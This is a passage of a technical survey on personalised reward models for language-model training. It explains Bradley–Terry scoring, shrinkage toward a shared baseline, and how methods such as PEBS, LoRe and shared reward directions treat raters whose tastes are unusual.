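# Personalised reward models pulled toward a shared baseline, and whose values they encode

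## Why reward models are personalised, and why they share a baseline

A reward model gives an answer a score that should reflect how much people prefer it. Raters, the people whose choices train or test the reward model, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The reward model learns to predict their picks, and developers then use it to train chatbots and other language models to write answers that score well.

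Most reward models give an answer the same score for everybody. A personalised reward model predicts which answers a particular rater would prefer, and researchers build such models because people disagree about what a good answer is. Each rater supplies little data, so designers tie each rater's model to a baseline shared by all raters and let it depart from that baseline only as far as the rater's choices justify. For somebody who has made few choices, the baseline determines most of the scores, so it matters whose preferences went into it.

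### From choices to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI set out the usual procedure for training a reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They hired people to read two summaries of the same Reddit post and choose the better one. They then took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the model to predict the choices.

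The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, links the number to the choice. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. Because only differences enter the formula, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

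The score then becomes a training signal. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y given prompt x, π₀ is the probability under the version it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model could produce kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data, and whose scores would mean little. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

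A developer can also use the score without retraining anything, by having the language model draft several answers and sending the user the highest-scoring one.

### One score for two raters

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case of disagreement in which some people like detailed answers and others like concise ones. Suppose one rater of each kind judges the same pairs, and both are perfectly consistent. Let d be the reward model's score for the detailed answer minus its score for the concise one. Each choice by the first rater adds −log σ(d) to the loss, and each choice by the second adds −log σ(−d). The sum is smallest at d = 0, so the best single reward model scores the two answers equally and gives each rater a 50% chance of choosing either one, even though both raters'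 choices are fully predictable.

Now suppose 70 raters out of 100 always want detail and 30 never do. The best d is then log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the pooled reward model (one model fitted to everybody's choices without regard to who made them) predicts a 70% chance that each rater will choose the detailed answer. It therefore favours the detailed answer for everyone, which is always right for the seventy and always wrong for the thirty. A hundred identical raters who each chose the detailed answer 70% of the time would produce the same fit. The Bradley–Terry model allows for that sort of noise, as Poddar and colleagues point out, but a single score can't represent lasting disagreement between people, so the model treats the thirty's preferences as noise. A language model trained on the score will give detailed answers to all hundred.

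It is harder to establish how often real people disagree this way. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate answers from 21 language models, mostly on contested or personal subjects. Among the American raters, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of coming first when it appeared beside other models. Some of that spread must be noise, because the same person can rate similar answers differently on different days. But people also disagreed about the answers to near-identical prompts, such as whether God exists.

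### One model for each rater

The opposite extreme is to fit a separate reward model to each rater's choices alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that this would in theory personalise best, given enough data. However, the amount of data needed is very large.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up. An existing reward model, left unchanged, converts each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. The simplest personal reward model is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number, and an answer's score is the weighted sum. Geometrically, the weights are a direction, and answers score higher the further they lie along it. Each choice a person makes between two answers adds the constraint that the chosen answer must lie further along that direction than the rejected one.

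A rater who has made twenty choices supplies twenty constraints on 4,096 unknown weights. Barring coincidences in the data, some set of weights fits all twenty choices, even if the rater tossed a coin each time, so a perfect fit is not evidence of the rater's taste. Infinitely many other sets of weights also fit all twenty, and they give different predictions for a twenty-first pair. The fitting procedure also has no natural stopping point, because once the model gets all twenty choices right, doubling every weight raises the probability it assigns to them.

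In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the dilemma similarly: separate models overfit, and a single shared model misses individual preferences. The problem with separate models is too little data, though. Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on three datasets, each with at least 53,000 samples and no more than eight raters. With that much data, individual reward models came second overall. They lost by up to 6% to a partly shared model, which learned from everyone's choices while keeping a component for each rater.

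### The compromise

A partly shared model splits each rater's score in two:

score for rater u = baseline score + individual deviation of rater u

Training then discourages large deviations, often with a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared size of the deviation. An enormous penalty forces every deviation to zero, so every rater gets the baseline. With no penalty and no other limit on the deviations, each rater gets a separate model. A penalty between these extremes pulls each rater's estimate toward the baseline, usually further when the rater has supplied less data. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage.

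Personalising a reward model can work when raters' tastes differ. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built 60 artificial raters with preset tastes, and at least two raters wanted opposite answers on 37% of the pairs. A single direction for the whole population predicted 52% of held-out choices, barely better than guessing, while a separate direction for each rater predicted 91%. When the same method was applied to human data, the individual part of the model gave no reliable gain, which makes the content of the baseline more important.

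### Four kinds of baseline

Researchers use at least four different baselines, and the choice affects whose preferences fill the gaps in a rater's data.

One kind of baseline is an **average fitted to the raters**. Eldagla and colleagues give each rater a set of weights w̄ + δ, where w̄ is shared and δ is specific to the rater, and fit both at once. Setting every δ to zero leaves the population direction, a single reward model for the whole group. Every pair counts equally in the fit, so a rater with 300 pairs has ten times the influence of one with 30. The baseline therefore reflects the raters in the dataset, especially those with the most pairs.

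Poddar and colleagues use **a prior on a hidden rater variable**, a list of numbers, z, that represents each person's taste. One network estimates z from a few of the rater's choices, and another scores answers given z. Training penalises estimates of z that differ from the prior, which is the distribution assumed for a rater before any of their choices are seen. The prior is only a distribution over numbers, so which answers it favours depends on the scoring network, which learns from all the raters in the training data.

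Cai and colleagues use a **learned starting point**. Each rater's weights begin at the same values, w₀, and move a few small steps toward fitting that person's choices. Training sets w₀ so that the model predicts well after those steps, so the best w₀ need not resemble the average rater. They also give extra influence to raters whose choices the model predicts badly, which can move w₀ further from the average.

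Finally, the baseline can be a **pretrained reward model**, one that existed before the current raters made any choices. The code released with *LoRe* includes an optional penalty meant to pull the shared scoring functions toward the pretrained reward head, the final scoring layer of such a model. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code mistakenly used part of an internal layer instead, and they corrected it. A pretrained baseline's preferences come from the data its developers used, which may include nothing from the current raters.

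These baselines can encode different values even when they serve the same raters. Eldagla and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between their fitted population direction and the pretrained reward head, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.01 on one dataset of human choices and 0.05 on another. Those figures alone exaggerate the difference, because the scores from the two directions still had correlations of 0.63 and 0.75. The two baselines give similar scores to many answers, but on the rest, the predictions for a rater with little data would depend on which baseline the designer had picked.

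### The raters behind the data

Much of the evidence on personalised reward models comes from four datasets. The numbers of choices per rater below for PRISM and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The Reddit figures come from Bose and colleagues, who kept only people with at least 50 choices.

| Dataset | Raters | Origin | Choices per rater |
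|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Online workers born in 75 countries | Median 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Paid raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Median 67 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 | Paid raters comparing summaries | About 4,000 on average |
| PersonalLLM | As many as the experimenter wants | Simulated from ten reward models | Set by the experimenter |

PRISM dates from late 2023. Its raters wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers and placed each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Researchers turn those ratings into choices between pairs of answers. The 8,011 conversations are almost all in English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans White, Western and educated. Little data is left for each rater once an experiment divides it up, and Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training examples per rater.

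Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, with 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The 15,000 participants sometimes attributed to it took part in a separate opinion survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in the same five countries. Each comparison is a choice among four answers, so it can yield three pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling from language models gives sets of answers with much the same values, so a rater with other values has no answer that reflects them. They therefore prompted a model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values".

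Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit TL;DR comparisons have by far the most choices per person, but they are poorly suited to studying personal taste. The researchers trained their raters to agree with them about what makes a good summary. Raters matched researchers 77% of the time, while researchers matched one another 73% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that a majority vote among the five most active raters agreed with each individual on 81% to 87% of choices, which leaves few individual differences for a pooled reward model to miss.

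All the raters in *PersonalLLM* are simulated. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts and had ten existing reward models score them. A simulated rater is a set of ten random weights, and its score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores. One setting, α, controls how much the raters differ. When α is very small, each rater's scores nearly match those of one reward model, and when it is large, the raters all prefer much the same answers. Experimenters can generate as many raters and choices as they like. Bose and colleagues made 2,000 raters, with 45 choices each for half of them and 9 each for the rest, while *PAFO* (2026), a study of fairness between raters, has 100 raters with 20 samples each.

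Results on simulated raters may not carry over to people. Zollo and colleagues disclaim any "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior" and offer their PersonalLLM dataset as a testing ground for methods. Its raters are perfectly consistent by construction, as Dong and colleagues note, whereas people are not. The simulation also especially suits models that represent each person as a weighted mixture of a few shared scoring functions, because the PersonalLLM raters were generated in exactly that form. Nobody knows whether human preferences have that form.

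A language model can also simulate raters by role-playing them, and *PRISM-X* compares this directly with real people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM raters to compare four chat systems, then had GPT-4o play each rater using their profile. Overall, the simulated raters ranked the four systems almost as the people did, but they were much worse at matching individual preferences. When shown a person's actual conversations, GPT-4o named that person's favourite system 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The people were not wholly consistent either, since they ranked their highest-rated system first in only 69% of cases.

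## How shrinkage treats typical and unusual raters

Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the shared baseline and an estimate made from the rater's own choices. The standard weight minimises the average error over all raters. Shrinkage helps raters near the baseline most, and it can give raters far from the baseline worse estimates than their own choices alone would.

### The shrinkage weight

Suppose a single number θ measures a rater's taste for brevity, positive for people who like short answers and negative for people who like long ones. A model fitted to that rater's choices alone gives an estimate x, which equals θ plus a random error with mean zero and variance V. Across raters, θ has mean m and variance T. If the shared baseline is the fitted average m, the shrunk estimate is

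estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·m

where the shrinkage weight w lies between 0 and 1. A small w damps the random error in x, but it also moves the estimate toward m, which is a mistake if the rater is far from m. For one rater, the expected squared error is

w²V + (1 − w)²(θ − m)²

Nobody knows θ − m for a particular rater, but its square averages T over all of them. The average error is therefore w²V + (1 − w)²T, which is smallest when

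w = T / (T + V)

V roughly halves each time a rater's number of choices doubles, so the weight w rises toward 1 as the rater supplies more data. With this weight, the average squared error is TV/(T + V). This is lower than both V, the error from using each rater's own estimate, and T, the error from giving everybody the baseline.

Designers also have to estimate T. The variance of the raw estimates across raters is T + V, because noise adds to the real differences, so the usual method subtracts the average V from the observed variance. T therefore depends on who is in the dataset. When most raters agree, T is small and the model gives little weight to each rater's own choices, including those of the one person who really does differ.

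### Penalties and priors

A ridge penalty on the individual deviation leads to the same formula. Choose the estimate e that minimises

(x − e)²/V + (e − m)²/T

The first term penalises departures from the rater's own data, and the second is a ridge penalty with strength 1/T. Setting the derivative to zero gives e = (T·x + V·m)/(T + V), the weighted average above.

A Bayesian would reach the same shrunk estimate by assuming, before seeing any choices, that θ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance T. If the error in x is also Gaussian, half the sum above equals the negative logarithm of the probability of e given the data, plus a constant, so the shrunk estimate is the most probable value. People who set the strength of a ridge penalty, such as the one on individual deviations in Reward Basis Decomposition, are in effect assuming how widely people's tastes vary.

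The match is only approximate for reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss is not a squared error. The formula also requires the penalty to weaken relative to the loss as a rater makes more choices. This happens when training sums the loss over a rater's choices, but if training averages the loss over each rater's choices, the penalty pulls a rater with 300 choices as hard as one with 30.

Evgeniou and Pontil brought this form of shrinkage into machine learning with *Regularized Multi-Task Learning* (2004), which treats related tasks the way a partly shared reward model treats raters. Market researchers had the same problem with consumers who answer only a few questions about products, and Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser describe ridge regression as a remedy. In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* (2007), Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia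 pulled each consumer's estimated preferences toward the population mean.

### A rater who dislikes brevity

Suppose the taste for brevity has mean 1 and variance T = 1 across raters. If tastes follow a bell curve, about 16% of raters have a value below zero, meaning they prefer long answers. For one such rater, with a true value of −1 and V = 4, the weight is 0.2 and the expected estimate is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = +0.6. The model will usually predict that this rater prefers short answers.

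Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error for this rater. The rater's own estimate and the baseline, which is 2 units off, each have an expected squared error of 4, while the shrunk estimate has one of 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.72. But a reward model has to predict which answer the rater will choose, and for two answers that differ only in length, the prediction depends on the sign of the estimate. Assuming Gaussian errors, the rater's own estimate, x, has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. The shrunk estimate has the correct, negative sign only if x falls below −4, so it has the wrong sign 93% of the time.

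| V | w | Expected estimate | Squared error, own estimate | Squared error, shrunk | Wrong sign, own estimate | Wrong sign, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 4 | 2.72 | 31% | 93% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 16% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 2% | 7% |

The number of choices needed to reach each value of V depends on how the two answers in each pair differ. If they always differed by a quarter of a unit in brevity and in nothing else, it would take about 16 choices under the Bradley–Terry model to reach V = 4, 65 to reach V = 1 and 260 to reach V = 0.25. The quarter of a unit is arbitrary, but on that assumption the median PRISM rater made just enough choices to reach V = 4, and the median Community Alignment rater made just enough to reach V = 1.

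The model's prediction is still reasonable given the available data. Of the raters in this population whose own estimate is −1 when V = 4, about 75% actually like brevity and made misleading choices by chance. Predicting short answers for the whole group is therefore wrong for about 25% of them, the raters whose choices reflected their real preferences.

### Who loses on squared error

In the lower two rows of the table, shrinkage makes even the squared error worse. To find when this happens, compare the shrunk error for one rater with V, the error of that rater's own estimate. The rater loses when

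w²V + (1 − w)²(θ − m)² > V

Moving w²V to the right and dividing by 1 − w leaves (1 − w)(θ − m)² > (1 + w)V. Substituting w = T/(T + V) then gives

(θ − m)² > 2T + V

The rater in the example is 2 units from the mean, a squared distance of 4. Shrinkage helps this rater when V = 4, because the threshold is 6, but hurts them when V = 1 or V = 0.25, because the threshold drops to 3 or 2.25. More data lowers the threshold, so shrinkage hurts more people, but it hurts each of them less because the pull toward the mean is weaker.

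Shrinkage cannot hurt raters within about 1.4 standard deviations of the mean, because the threshold never drops below 2T. If tastes follow a bell curve, shrinkage hurts at most 16% of raters. That share is 8% when V equals T and just over 1% when V is four times T.

Tastes may also fall into camps. Suppose a fraction q of raters have a true value of −1 and everyone else has +1. The mean is then 1 − 2q and T is 4q(1 − q). Putting these into the condition shows that the smaller camp loses when V is below 4(1 − q)(1 − 3q), which can happen only if it makes up less than a third of the raters. The smaller the camp, the more choices each member must make before their expected estimate has the right sign. At 30% of raters, V must fall below 2.1, but at 10% it must fall below 0.45, which takes nearly five times as many choices. A ridge penalty corresponds to a prior with one peak, and a prior with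 two would suit such a population better.

### Total error and individual error

The formula so far takes T and m as known. In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein proved a stronger result that assumes nothing about how the true values vary. It applies to k separate estimates, each with an error variance of 1, where k is at least 3. If S is the sum of the squared estimates, multiplying every estimate by 1 − (k − 2)/S gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. This expected error is k for the raw estimates. For the shrunk ones, it is 2 if all the true values are zero, and it rises toward k as the true values move away from zero.

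Efron and Morris (1975) connected this to the shrinkage weight in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. If the true values vary around zero with variance T, then (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + T), which is 1 − w when V = 1. James and Stein's method therefore estimates the weight from the spread of the data.

Shrinkage is guaranteed to reduce the total expected error, but not the expected error for each individual. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, illustrate this with success scores for heart surgery at ten New York hospitals, measured relative to the state average. The method moves every score 68.8% of the way to the average, so the best hospital drops from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total error falls from 10 to about 4.5. But no method can guarantee a lower expected error for every hospital, because no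 estimate of a single quantity is better than the raw one for all possible true values. The James–Stein method reduces the total by allowing larger errors for some hospitals in exchange for smaller ones for others. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would agree to a trade that gives every hospital's error equal weight. If the weights are sufficiently unequal, the guarantee fails.

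Averaging over raters lets an error in one person's favour offset an error at another's expense, even though the second person gains nothing from it. Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2023) call this the "tyranny of the majority" in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*. They argue that when a decision concerns a particular person, such as whether to dismiss a teacher, the right target is accuracy for that person. A personal reward model makes this kind of decision every time it picks an answer for its user.

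### A cap on the pull

Efron and Morris had proposed a remedy in 1971. Their limited-translation estimators follow the shrinkage formula for most people but cap how far it can move anyone from their own estimate. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extended the method to several quantities at once. For one taste with a known mean, their rule works as follows:

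1. Measure how far the rater's own estimate is from the mean, in units of √(T + V), the standard deviation of the raw estimates.
2. If the distance is at most c, shrink as usual.
3. If it is greater, move the estimate only as far as it would have moved at distance c, which is cV/√(T + V).

With c = 1, T = 1 and V = 4, no estimate can move more than 1.79. The estimate for the rater at −1 now has the wrong sign 65% of the time, down from 93%, though the squared error barely changes. The cap reduces error more for raters further out. Ordinary shrinkage gives a rater at −3 an expected squared error of 10.4, and the error grows without limit for more extreme raters. With the cap, it can't exceed 7.2 for any rater, though that is still more than the 4 they would get with no shrinkage.

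This protection weakens noise reduction for everyone else. Ghosh and colleagues show that the cap gives up a fixed share of the average reduction in error, which depends on c and the number of quantities but not on T or V. For one taste and c = 1, that share is about 15%. In the example, the average squared error over all raters rises from 0.8 to 1.28, still far below the 4 without shrinkage. A tighter cap protects outliers more but raises the average error further.

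In 1975, Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave better estimates for 15 of the 18. It gave a worse estimate for Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was an exceptional hitter. He started at .400, the James–Stein method predicted .290, and he hit .346. Capping how far shrinkage can move each estimate keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error, and it gave a prediction of .351 for Clemente. The cap also lowers the largest possible expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 without shrinkage.

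The same cap made the prediction for Thurman Munson worse. He started at .178 and hit .316 over the rest of the season. The James–Stein method had raised his estimate to .244, but the cap held it at .218. 45 at bats were too few to tell an unusual hitter like Clemente from an unlucky one like Munson. Efron and Morris expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew his record from other seasons.

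Giacomini and colleagues instead give each person a separate weight, computed from that person's own history, because using a single T for everyone would mean assuming that all people are equally likely to be far from the mean. One version compares how well the common mean and the person's own average predicted that person's past results, and gives more weight to whichever did better. A rater whose choices the baseline repeatedly mispredicts would then depend on it less. In a simplified setting, they show that weights that respond to a person's distance from the mean help more when extreme individuals are more common. But each weight is noisy too, because it is estimated from one person's few observations.

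### A personal rating scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the classical formula to reward models almost unchanged. PRISM's raters scored answers from 0 to 100, and they used the scale differently. Some gave high scores to nearly everything, and some kept all their scores within a narrow range. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, leaves a shared reward model as it is and predicts the rating that rater j will give an answer as

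rating = αⱼ × shared score + βⱼ

The slope αⱼ is the number of rating points that correspond to one unit of shared score for that rater, and the offset βⱼ raises or lowers all of that rater's scores by the same amount. The shared score comes from a Qwen2.5-7B language model that Raj trained on PRISM raters' pooled choices, and it predicts 64% of choices by people outside its training data.

The algorithm has four steps:

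1. Fit a slope and an offset to each rater's scores by ordinary least squares, and calculate the sampling variance V of each.
2. Estimate T for the slopes by taking their variance across raters and subtracting the average V. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
3. Average the slopes over all raters, giving more weight to the more precise ones.
4. Move each rater's slope toward that average with w = T/(T + V), then treat the offsets in the same way.

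Raj ran this on 1,394 PRISM raters, who each gave between 6 and 144 ratings. The raters' offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and single ratings scattered around the common fit by about 23.5 points. With these figures, the formula gives an offset weight of about 0.56 to a rater with 6 ratings and 0.97 to one with 144.

| Calibration | Typical error on held-out ratings, in points | Change from common calibration |
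|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each rater, unshrunk | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| Separate fit for each rater, shrunk (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater their own calibration. Shrinkage adds only a further 0.4 points of improvement, though it beat the unshrunk fit for 77.3% of raters. It matters more for people with few ratings. PEBS beat the common calibration once a rater had given 5 ratings, while unshrunk fits needed 20 to match it. At around 3 ratings, PEBS did worse than the common calibration, and Raj advises waiting until a rater has 5.

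Nearly all of the gain comes from the offset. Shrinking offsets alone gave a gain of 7.46%, against 0.74% for slopes alone. The offset gain remained even when Raj shuffled the shared scores so that they carried no information about the answers. This suggests that PEBS mostly estimates how generous or harsh each rater is.

The gain falls under stricter tests, to 7.55% when the model has to predict each rater's later ratings from earlier ones and to 5.88% when it has to predict ratings from an entirely unseen conversation. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups users around learned prototypes, gained 8.13% on the unseen-conversation test. PEBS gained 9.66% on PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings from 100 people. It gained only 0.5% on MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, although a formula for forecasting the benefit had predicted 18%.

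Individual calibration reduced the error for 71.9% of PRISM raters and increased it for 28.1%, compared with the common calibration. Outcomes varied most among raters with few ratings. Raj recommends auditing minority raters separately wherever rare, extreme views matter. Demographic data would be a poor substitute for individual calibration, because only gender, of six characteristics, was reliably related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

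The gains are much more concentrated when measured by the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers. That loss fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of raters accounted for the improvement. Raj attributes the improvement to raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because an offset cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so only the slope can change the predicted probability of a choice.

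PEBS also failed badly with some underlying language models. On HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores answers for qualities such as coherence and verbosity, it increased the error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B after training on coherence, though it reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium. In both failures, the trained model's predictions bunched around one or two values. These results are weak evidence about people, since HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters and Raj treated each of the five qualities as a separate rater. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS improved results with all three reward models that Raj tried.

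The scale of a score can matter when the score is used to train a language model, because halving the slope has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the original model. Raj ran one reinforcement-learning experiment in which training on uncorrected scores collapsed once the language model had drifted beyond a certain distance. Training on PEBS-corrected scores did not collapse, and a judge model scored the result 2.16 higher. Raj describes the experiment in a single sentence and does not explain whose slope and offset the training used, so it is hard to tell whether personalisation contributed to the result.

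As long as the slope is positive, PEBS predicts that a rater will prefer the answer with the higher shared score, because multiplying both scores by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order. Raj proves this and finds it in the data, where the common and personal calibrations both predict 68.34% of choices correctly. Adding up all the raters' calibrated scores would also preserve the ranking, since each is an increasing function of the same shared score. PEBS therefore personalises the scale, but the ranking of answers still comes entirely from the pooled reward model.

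Raj reports that relabelling preference pairs with PEBS-corrected scores and training new language models on them raised accuracy on unseen raters' choices by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But when the slopes are positive, the corrected scores give every pair the same label as the shared scores would, so the new labels don't reflect individual taste.

A rater whose preferences ran opposite to the shared score would need a negative slope. After shrinkage, only one of the 1,394 raters had one, and it was barely below zero. Raj does not say how many slopes were negative before shrinkage, so some raters, like the one who disliked brevity, may have made choices that showed a real reversal, which shrinkage then removed from their slopes.

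## Shared reward directions with individual weights

PEBS gives nearly all raters the same ranking of answers. Several research groups use much the same design to rank answers differently for different raters. They learn a small set of scoring functions from all raters' choices and give each rater a personal mixture of them.

### From an answer to a personal score

Bose and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both compute the score in three steps:

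1. An existing reward model, frozen during training, turns prompt x and answer y into the embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A matrix V holds K shared reward directions, one in each column. Each direction turns the embedding into a single score, so the answer now has K scores.
3. Rater u has K weights, w_u, and the personal score is the weighted sum of the K scores.

In symbols,

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

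Suppose two raters share two reward directions, one for brevity and one for warmth, but weight them differently. Answer A scores 2 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and answer B scores 0 and 2. A rater with weights 1 and 0.5 gives A a score of 2.5 and B a score of 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an 82% chance of choosing A. For a rater with weights 0.2 and 1, the scores are 1.4 and 2, and the chance of choosing A is 35%.

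The product V w_u is a direction in the embedding space, so each rater has a personal direction, as they would with a separate model. But that direction must be a weighted sum of the K shared ones. The span of V is the set of all such sums.

This restriction greatly reduces the data needed. Separate models for 200 raters have 819,200 weights in total. With eight shared directions, the total is 34,368, of which only 1,600 are specific to individual raters. The restriction also makes noise harder to fit. If the eight directions were fixed beforehand, there would be about an 18% chance that some set of eight weights fits twenty coin tosses perfectly, compared with near certainty for 4,096 weights.

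### Adding a new rater

Training fits V and all the raters' weights together. When a new rater arrives, the developer freezes V and fits only the K new weights, by minimising

−Σ log σ(Δᵀ V w)

where Δ is the embedding of the chosen answer minus the embedding of the rejected one. With V frozen, each choice supplies K known score differences, and the task becomes ordinary logistic regression. It has no false minima for the fitting procedure to get stuck in, and it is small enough to run on the rater's own device.

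A new rater's choices never alter V, so the raters in the original training data determine which differences between people the model can represent. The new rater's choices only set that rater's position among those differences.

### Positive and negative weights

In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so a personal direction is a weighted average of the shared directions. With three shared directions, the possible tastes form a triangle with those directions at its corners, and a rater whose taste lies outside it gets a point on the edge. The constraint also limits how the model can represent a rater who likes the same things as somebody else but chooses less reliably. That rater needs a shorter direction, and LoRe can shorten a direction only by mixing in other shared directions.

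The published training objective has no penalty for being far from the average rater. It averages the loss over each rater's choices before summing across raters, so a rater with 10 choices influences V as much as one with 1,000. Bose and colleagues chose the number of directions, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out choices.

With only one direction, v, everyone's weight must be 1, and LoRe reduces to a pooled reward model. Dropping the rule that weights add up to one wouldn't help much. Every rater's score would still be a non-negative multiple of the same score, so no two raters could rank a pair of answers in opposite orders.

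Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so a single direction can represent two raters with opposite tastes. They point out that one direction with signed weights covers the same rewards as two opposite directions, v and −v, with non-negative weights. The proof is short:

- Any non-negative mixture a·v + b·(−v) equals (a − b)·v, which is a signed multiple of v.
- Any signed multiple c·v is such a mixture. If c is positive or zero, take a = c and b = 0. If c is negative, take a = 0 and b = −c.

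Under LoRe's rule that a + b = 1, the multiple a − b can only range from −1 to 1. This limits the strength of a preference but allows either sign. On Eldagla and colleagues' artificial raters, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices with one direction and 89% with two. Their own method predicted 89% with one direction.

The disadvantage of non-negative weights shrinks as directions are added. K + 1 well-placed directions with non-negative weights can point anywhere that K directions with signed weights can, so LoRe needs only one extra column to match them, provided that training places the columns well.

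A single signed direction is still very restrictive. Any two raters with non-zero weights must agree on every pair or disagree on every pair, so it can't represent one person who cares about brevity and another who cares about warmth. Complete reversals also seem to be rare among fitted raters. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one direction to 200 Community Alignment raters five times, only 13 of the 1,000 resulting weights were negative. But their method, like PEBS, shrinks individual weights toward the group, so the raw choices may contain more reversals than the fitted weights do.

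### Prototypes, learned features and adapters

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 1950 psychological model in which each person has an ideal point, an imaginary perfect answer, and prefers answers closer to it. One version of PAL learns K prototype ideal points and places each rater at a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A shared network maps answers into a space where distance reflects perceived similarity. This version can represent someone who likes medium-length answers, whereas a direction that measures length can only favour longer or shorter ones. In the other version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so what a rater wants can vary with the question.

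Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of PAL, that the number of choices needed from each rater grows with K and not with the embedding length, D. But the proof requires on the order of D² raters, which is about 17 million people for D = 4,096. The theorem therefore explains why sharing helps but offers little assurance about datasets with a few thousand raters.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) propose Google DeepMind's version, the reward-feature model, in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They took a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, replaced its final layer with K outputs, which are the features, and trained the network on choices labelled by rater. The features are learned specifically to predict different people's choices, and a rater's weight on each feature can be positive or negative. Only the number of features and any regularisation,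 such as a ridge penalty, limit how much raters' reward models can differ. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features the model can become a set of independent reward models.

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model on the same ten choices did no better than using the pooled model unchanged. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters fail to capture how raters differ. If so, this is a problem for LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition, which both use embeddings from a reward model trained on pooled choices. But the comparison doesn't establish this, because the last layer has some two thousand weights,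 far too many to fit reliably from ten choices.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, personalise the inside of the network. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (unrelated to LoRe), which leaves a large weight matrix Θ in place and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Rater i's version is

Θ_i = Θ_init + B W_i

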